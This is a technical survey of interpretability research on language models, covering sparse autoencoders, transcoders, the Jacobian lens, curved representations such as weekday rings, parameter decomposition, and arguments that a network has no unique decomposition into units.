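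Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of Elhage and colleagues' basic results. But the networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real ones. They also based their case partly on InceptionV1's later layers being more polysemantic, which Cammarata now attributes to that network's architecture.

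Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

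### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a toy model the experimenters know the features. In a real network they have to find the directions from the activations alone, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes an activation for each latent i from the activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the latents' directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

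The number of latents, F, is normally larger than the number of dimensions of x. Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the biases to minimise the average of this loss over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, so that only a few are active on any input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of each direction in the penalty. Otherwise, an autoencoder could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

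The penalty also makes latent activations too small. If x is a unit vector in one latent's direction, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2 instead of the correct value, 1. A variant called TopK avoids this problem by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the others to zero. The researcher then has to choose k instead of λ, and k is the same for simple and complicated inputs.

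More powerful algorithms than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exist for finding feature directions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so an MLP layer could plausibly extract the same features. This makes it more likely that the network can access the SAE's latents, though not that it uses them.

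### From one layer to a production model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion vectors of neuron activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents.

One latent responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which could be considered a broad but sensible category. Another neuron in this model is harder to fit into one category, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. These are ReLU neurons, which have no negative activations, so the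 mixture can't result from failing to separate positive activations from negative ones.

For a broader comparison, one of the researchers scored neurons and latents without knowing which were which, sampling weak activations as well as strong ones. The researcher considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score of 0 meant that the researcher could not form a hypothesis. This is good evidence that the latents are easier to describe, although it comes from a very small model and a single researcher's scores.

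The evidence that the model uses these directions is more indirect. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to its predictions, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The SAE's training loss doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the activations, so training didn't favour latents whose effects on the output match the inputs that activate them. Many latents match anyway, which suggests they reflect something in the model. Bricken and colleagues also found a close counterpart of the Arabic latent in a second transformer trained from another random seed, but they stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of such features.

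In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

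The team tested what a latent does by fixing its activation at a chosen value. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent responds to errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not to a misspelling in an English sentence. Holding it at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the code was faulty, holding the latent at a large negative value made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

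These effects fit the descriptions, which the researchers had based only on the inputs that activate each latent. Activations far beyond the normal range are weaker evidence about what a latent does at its usual strength, and ablation is more informative about that. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the model assigns a higher probability to "sad" than to "happy". *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that removing the latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on this difference. This resembles an intermediate step in working out the answer.

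In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most of these directions do not simply match single neurons. The dictionary was far from complete, however. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. A concept tended to get its own latent only if it was common enough relative to the size of the dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries also divided topics more finely. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

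### Circuits built from latents

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network. To explain how latents at one point produce latents at another, researchers have to account for the nonlinear MLP layers in between. Transcoders avoid this difficulty by imitating those layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output there and at every later layer:

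a^ℓ = JumpReLU(E^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = D^(1→ℓ) a¹ + D^(2→ℓ) a² + … + D^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the latents' activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the imitation error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

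Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer transformer, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, but the replacement still often behaved differently from the original.

They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's errors, and fix the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation at the values from the original run. The outputs now match exactly, and the influence of one latent on another becomes linear:

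edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If latent s has an activation of 4 and its weight to latent t is 0.5, it contributes 2 to t's input. The weight adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. An attribution graph shows these contributions, along with those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An algorithm then prunes the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

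In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to latents that promote "DAG". The graph cannot show why attention heads moved information from those words, because the method holds the attention weights fixed.

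The error terms guarantee exact agreement on the output, so that agreement doesn't show that the original model works this way. The evidence for a graph comes from interventions, in which Ameisen and colleagues altered latents' directions in the original model and checked whether later activations changed as predicted from the graph. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Ameisen and colleagues also note that the same procedure works with MLP neurons in place of transcoder latents, so a readable graph does not by itself favour directions.

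### The Jacobian lens

SAEs and transcoders select directions that reconstruct a network's activations well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which selects directions by their effects on what a model goes on to write. At each layer, it assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary.

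A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the inputs are the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and the outputs are the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream into a logit for each token, so the product W_U J_ℓ has one row per token. The row for "spider" is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, most raises the logit of "spider" now or later. To read an activation h, the lens computes softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), where norm is the model's usual normalisation and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of h. Averaging over prompts matters because a single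 prompt's Jacobian would mix the general tendency to produce a word with the particular use of a concept in that prompt.

Only about 25 of these lens directions are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space, which is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few lens directions with positive weights, accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations.

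For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at those layers, and that the swap did not work simply because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction.

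To test whether the J-space is privileged, the researchers compared it with other directions that carry the same concept. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept, and split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented it from altering the concept's J-space coordinates at later layers. In a similar experiment on reporting a chosen item, such as a sport, the success rates were 59% for the J-space part and 5% for the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size.

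The result for reports is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The result for unspoken reasoning steps is more surprising. It also shows a weakness in using reconstruction to identify units, because an SAE's loss favours directions that explain more of the variance, and here directions that explained only a small share of it had most of the effect.

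The model does some of its work outside the J-space, however. After a passage in Spanish, swapping the "Spanish" direction for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language in some other way. This makes it doubtful that each feature has exactly one direction. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, nearly eliminated correct answers to two-step questions but left sentiment classification almost intact.

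In a test of the weights in the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output vectors of individual neurons no more than random ones. The test passes each direction through the layer by itself, which never happens in normal use. The lens is also approximate, covers only concepts with single-token names, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. In some layers, the MLP amplified the SAE directions most closely aligned with the J-space even more than the lens directions, so those SAE directions may be closer to what the model uses.

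### From possible packing to recovered packing

The toy models prove that training can produce superposition, but not that a particular language model relies on it or that a particular SAE has found the directions the model uses. In the toy experiments, researchers could compare each direction with a known feature. Nobody has a list of Claude's features to compare against, and researchers choose how many latents an SAE's dictionary contains.

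Steering only partly fills this gap, because it can work even when the direction is inaccurate. If a latent points 30 degrees away from the direction the network uses, its component along that direction is still 87% of its length (cos 30°), so steering with the latent could have nearly the expected effect. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such misalignment might explain why their latents matched the descriptions less well at low activations.

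An SAE can misidentify which features are present even if its dictionary is perfect. Suppose it had learned the five pentagon directions exactly, and features 1 and 3 were both present at full strength. It could reconstruct the activation perfectly with those two latents, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or with feature 2's latent alone, for a penalty of 0.618λ. The loss is lower with the single latent, even though feature 2 is absent. How often this happens in a language model depends on how often features with overlapping directions occur together, which researchers cannot measure directly without already knowing the features.

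## The case for subspaces, curved shapes and parts of the weights

The activation of a neuron or an SAE latent is a single number, which is enough for a property that is present to some degree, such as French text, but may not be enough for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle. Some researchers therefore look for units with several dimensions, such as planes, or for curves within them. Others split up the weights instead of the activations.

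### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature is reducible, meaning that simpler features would do, if some rotation and shift gives it coordinates a and b that meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the inputs fall into two separate groups, in one of which b is always zero, as might happen if each breed of dog had its own direction. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

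Suppose a network places the days on a circle, with d running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday:

position(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

On the first coordinate, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. A tilted direction can give every day a different value, but the value rises for part of the week and falls for the rest, so no fixed shift along it always means "one day later". In the plane, one day later is always the same rotation of about 51 degrees, which a single matrix can perform.

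Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then found the plane in which the starting day's activations formed a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer's activation from a prompt about the other day.

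The model therefore reads the starting day from the plane, but it doesn't necessarily compute the answer by rotation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the step at which Llama-3.1-8B combines a month with a number to the MLP at layer 18, and found that it performs ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the team copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The circle for the resulting month was not reliably detectable at that token position until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

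The sum has its own circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point. Removing just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. Each of the 28 writes to the plane for one period, and the contributions within a plane add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum.

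Neurons and planes are both useful units in this account. The neurons do the calculation, but the result is an angle in a plane, which no single neuron's activation gives. The model represents the input months on a circle, but it does not add by moving around that circle. Mistral 7B may work differently. Feucht and colleagues also attribute such shapes to the statistics of the training data, so finding a circle is not evidence that a model computes with it.

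### A ring or seven spokes

That study is part of Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), which began in May and presents curved shapes in activations as a way to understand and control models. Another Goodfire study, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), makes the strongest claim for the curves themselves. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The team fitted curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages, then moved activations from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

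Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the values in between, while moving along the straight line often made the answer jump. On average, outputs along straight lines were 2.8 times as far from those the model produces without intervention as outputs along the curve were. When the researchers searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the paths they found lay closer to the fitted curve than straight lines did.

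But a smooth curve can fit any seven points. If the curve is a unit, the points between the days should also mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by moving activations around the ring at layer 2. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, where changes in activations translate fairly directly into changes in output. At layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed rapidly between days.

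They then tested whether the gaps between days represented anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a day's representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by at most about a minute, while a change of the same size outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

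Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. A spoke therefore behaves much like an ordinary direction, with distance along it reflecting confidence. On this evidence, seven overlapping directions in calendar order describe the weekdays about as well as a continuous ring does. The result also weakens the claim that the feature is irreducible. If activations occupy only seven points, a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the days, which makes the feature partly a mixture in Engels and colleagues' sense. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, and that colours, for example, might behave differently.

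In an older proposal that also focuses on regions of space, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and others suggested in 2022 that networks could be interpreted through polytopes, which are flat-sided regions. In a ReLU network, each input switches every neuron on or off. Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a polytope, within which the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to explain one by one. In Engels and colleagues' summary of the proposal, a linear representation could be valid in regions with few boundaries between polytopes. To show that such regions are functional units, researchers would have to find that boundaries cluster where the network starts to treat inputs differently. The seven spokes fit this idea but don't test it directly, because Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of counting boundaries. Models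 with smooth nonlinearities such as SiLU don't have exact polytopes.

### Counting characters

A quantity with many values is a better test of a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model must compare the space left with the length of the next word, although tokens don't come with character counts.

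The team averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, and a researcher who saw only that result might have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 values, because they would need either a huge range or tiny gaps. Giving each value its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and it also makes comparison easy. If the count and the line width were angles a and b on a circle, their dot product would be:

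(cos a, sin a) · (cos b, sin b) = cos(a − b)

The dot product of two points on the curve is largest when the points match, whereas the product of two plain numbers would keep growing as the numbers grew. In Haiku, an attention head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the remaining space.

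When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count within those six dimensions, which changed whether the model broke the line. The symbols "@@", which mark positions in files that compare versions of code, also diverted the attention of the relevant heads and disrupted the prediction.

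This evidence is better than the evidence for the weekday ring, though it comes from one task in one model. The intermediate points correspond to real counts, the interventions had specific effects, and the model's attention heads operate on the curve.

### What an SAE does to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten latents covered overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten closely reproduced the curve. This description was accurate but needlessly complicated, a problem the team calls a "complexity tax". Yet the researchers had made little progress by probing and patching before they had the latents.

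The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE divides a curve into pieces. Suppose activations fill a circle of radius 1 and N latents point to evenly spaced points on it. Reconstructing a point midway between two neighbouring latents takes both, with activations that add up to 1/cos(π/N). This is 2 for three latents, 1.05 for ten and about 1.0005 for a hundred. Adding latents always reduces this sum, and so the penalty, but by less and less. In the counting task, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so larger ones didn't simply divide it more finely.

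In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of known shapes. With a moderate number of active latents, a small group of latents together described a whole shape. With fewer, the shape was split across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents covered it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that SAEs trained on real networks also spread shapes over partly overlapping latents. For example, a latent for cold weather covered one end of a temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat covered the other. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that, in open models, automatic labels often miss the role of latents in counting.

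Bhalla and colleagues conclude that geometric objects should be basic units of interpretability, and they search for these objects by grouping latents that are active together. *Inside BSF* (bdtechtalks) describes a method developed by Goodfire that decomposes activations into small subspaces instead of single directions.

A smooth plot is weak evidence for this conclusion, because activations that change gradually with temperature trace a curve whether or not the network uses the curve's shape.

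### Splitting the weights

One argument for studying weights is that activations reflect the dataset as well as the computation. The activations for months may form a circle because of patterns in the training text, even if the model does its month arithmetic another way. The weights stay the same for every input and determine the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that it is hard to use explanations based on activations to edit a model precisely or predict its behaviour on a different kind of text.

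Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁vᵀ₁ + u₂vᵀ₂ + … + u_C vᵀ_C + Δ

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A single neuron's input weights have this form, so the method could return neurons, but it can also return parts spread over many neurons. The matrix can be split into more terms than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

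Countless sums of subcomponents give the same matrix, so the method has to choose among them. A second network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may stay intact, shrink or disappear. Training minimises both the importances and the change this multiplication causes in the model's output.

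The output should stay the same under every permitted combination of ablations. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method should count both as important. Because nobody can try every combination, the 2026 version, called adversarial parameter decomposition, samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to encourage simpler parts.

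The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used attributions, which estimate each component's influence on the output. It was limited to toy models, including one of superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more stable method that handled slightly larger models and identified their known mechanisms more accurately. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover such mechanisms even when they don't correspond to neurons, heads or layers.

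The largest model its developers have reported decomposing is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The 2026 method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. In the attention layers, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicted emotions, which is evidence that at least some subcomponents work as described.

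If the subcomponents are real units, the model should work when only the important ones remain. Keeping only those with an importance above 0.5 raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. Optimisation also found harmful combinations of ablations, with a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search.

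They also saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input along v was positive or negative. This resembles the two poles of a gated neuron, so moving from activations to weights has not removed the problem of mixed functions. The method predicted more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each had its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when the team matched the training objectives.

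In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. One commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for it. The figure of 205 subcomponents per token doesn't establish whether they are, because training rewards low importances and the resulting model predicts text less well than the original.

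## The case that no decomposition is privileged

Advocates of neurons, directions and larger objects generally assume that a network has one correct set of units, but a fourth group doubts this. They argue that several incompatible divisions of a network can pass the available tests equally well, so it may be a mistake to speak of "the" units.

Two descriptions of a network can be compatible. Llama's 28 addition neurons and the planes they write to are parts of the same explanation. The doubts concern descriptions that conflict, such as two explanations that assign the same step to different neurons, or different roles to the same neuron.

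### Two routes to the same output

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data could determine it uniquely. If we can observe only the sum of two numbers, for example, we can't identify either number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to explanations of networks. Finding an explanation is an identifiable task if exactly one candidate fits the evidence best, apart from differences that researchers agree to ignore, such as a rotation of the coordinates.

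The paper's smallest example has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal components that both copy it, so A = X and B = X. The output is 1 if either component is 1:

Y = A or B

Y therefore always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit behind this behaviour with a faithfulness test, setting everything outside each candidate to 0:

- keeping A and B: the output is X, which is correct
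- keeping only A: the output is X, which is correct
- keeping only B: the output is X, which is correct
- keeping neither: the output is 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1

Three of the four candidates get a perfect score, and more data won't separate them because all three are correct on every input. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. A researcher who reports that A carries the input to the output has picked one of several equally good answers.

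Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when more than one cause is sufficient for it. Language models have similar redundancy, for instance among the six Llama neurons that handle "an".

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs (P and Q), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation consisted of a way to build XOR from simpler logic gates and a mapping from those gates to the neurons that computed them.

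The team first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its variables. For example, XOR is 1 when both of these variables are 1:

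- OR: at least one input is 1
- NAND: the inputs are not both 1

When both inputs are 1, OR is 1 and NAND is 0. When both are 0, OR is 0 and NAND is 1. XOR is 0 in both cases. If we run the algorithm with both inputs at 1 but replace NAND with its value from the other case, both variables are 1 and the result is 1. If a neuron holds the value of NAND, copying in its activation from the other case should make the network output 1 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 assignments of variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

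A second XOR network, described in the paper's appendix, helps to explain the large numbers. Two of its neurons activate most when both inputs are 0, less when one input is 1, and least when both are 1. A logic gate outputs only two values, so the researcher must decide where to divide the three levels. The neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, if the cut is above the middle level, and a NAND gate if the cut is below it. In half of the 24 readings of one circuit, the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half they are reversed.

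Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring gates to be two-valued. If we say that both neurons track how many inputs are 1, we don't need a cutoff to divide their activations into two values. Other conflicts would remain, since the variable "P or Q" fits two different neurons in this network equally well.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started with algorithms. The true numbers for circuits are higher, because the team had to skip the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment of variables to neurons.

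Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. The team had expected a reduction because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. Language models perform many different tasks, which might limit the alternatives in the same way, but they are also far larger than these networks. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 inputs, the team could search only the last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. In pretrained language models, too, the circuit that researchers find can vary with minor experimental choices.

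### Matching any algorithm to any network

The search that starts with algorithms is based on a theory called causal abstraction. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if we can map its activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have the same effects as interventions on the other. Researchers usually train the map, which converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h). They replace some of these coordinates with their values from another input, convert the result back into activations with the inverse map φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network.

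Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this criterion can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task if φ can be any invertible function. For any network that solves the task and any algorithm for it, some φ gives a perfect match. The proof requires that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs never produce identical activations, and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

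If different inputs always produce different activations, every layer contains complete information about the input. A flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself by recovering the input, calculating whatever variable the algorithm requires, and selecting activations that lead to the right output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

They also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names recurred. With nonlinear maps, models with random weights matched the algorithm with 100% interchange accuracy, although they could not do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters,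 began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training.

In practice, the maps couldn't match everything. In a simpler task, checking whether pairs of vectors were equal, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. Requiring maps to work on new names could therefore rule out some false matches.

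Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. But a linear map can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace, which is roughly what advocates of directions believe. A map that leaves the coordinates unchanged can find only variables held by separate groups of neurons. In each case, the researcher decides before running the analysis what kind of unit it can find. The choice of map can also affect where a function seems to be. In the vector task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables had become harder to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

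A good result with a linear map is still informative, because such a map can fail. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this might lead someone to favour the linear view, but they can't justify that intuition formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

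### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. One example is the match Sutter and colleagues found between an algorithm and a random model.

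The paper proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates and specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which candidate explanations they are considering, and how they measure error. In the two-pathway example, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside a circuit is off, the candidates are the four possible circuits, and the error is how often the output is wrong. If several candidates tie, the researcher should report all of them, for instance by saying that either pathway is sufficient.

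Researchers would also run the same method on randomised copies of the network and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

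An explanation can beat a null baseline without being unique. A trained XOR network might easily beat random ones and still have tens of thousands of explanations. The remedy depends on why there are so many. If the evidence is only correlational, as with probes, restricting the candidates helps, for example by allowing only simple probes. If the network has redundant pathways, researchers need to ask more questions, usually through more interventions. When at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number that do.

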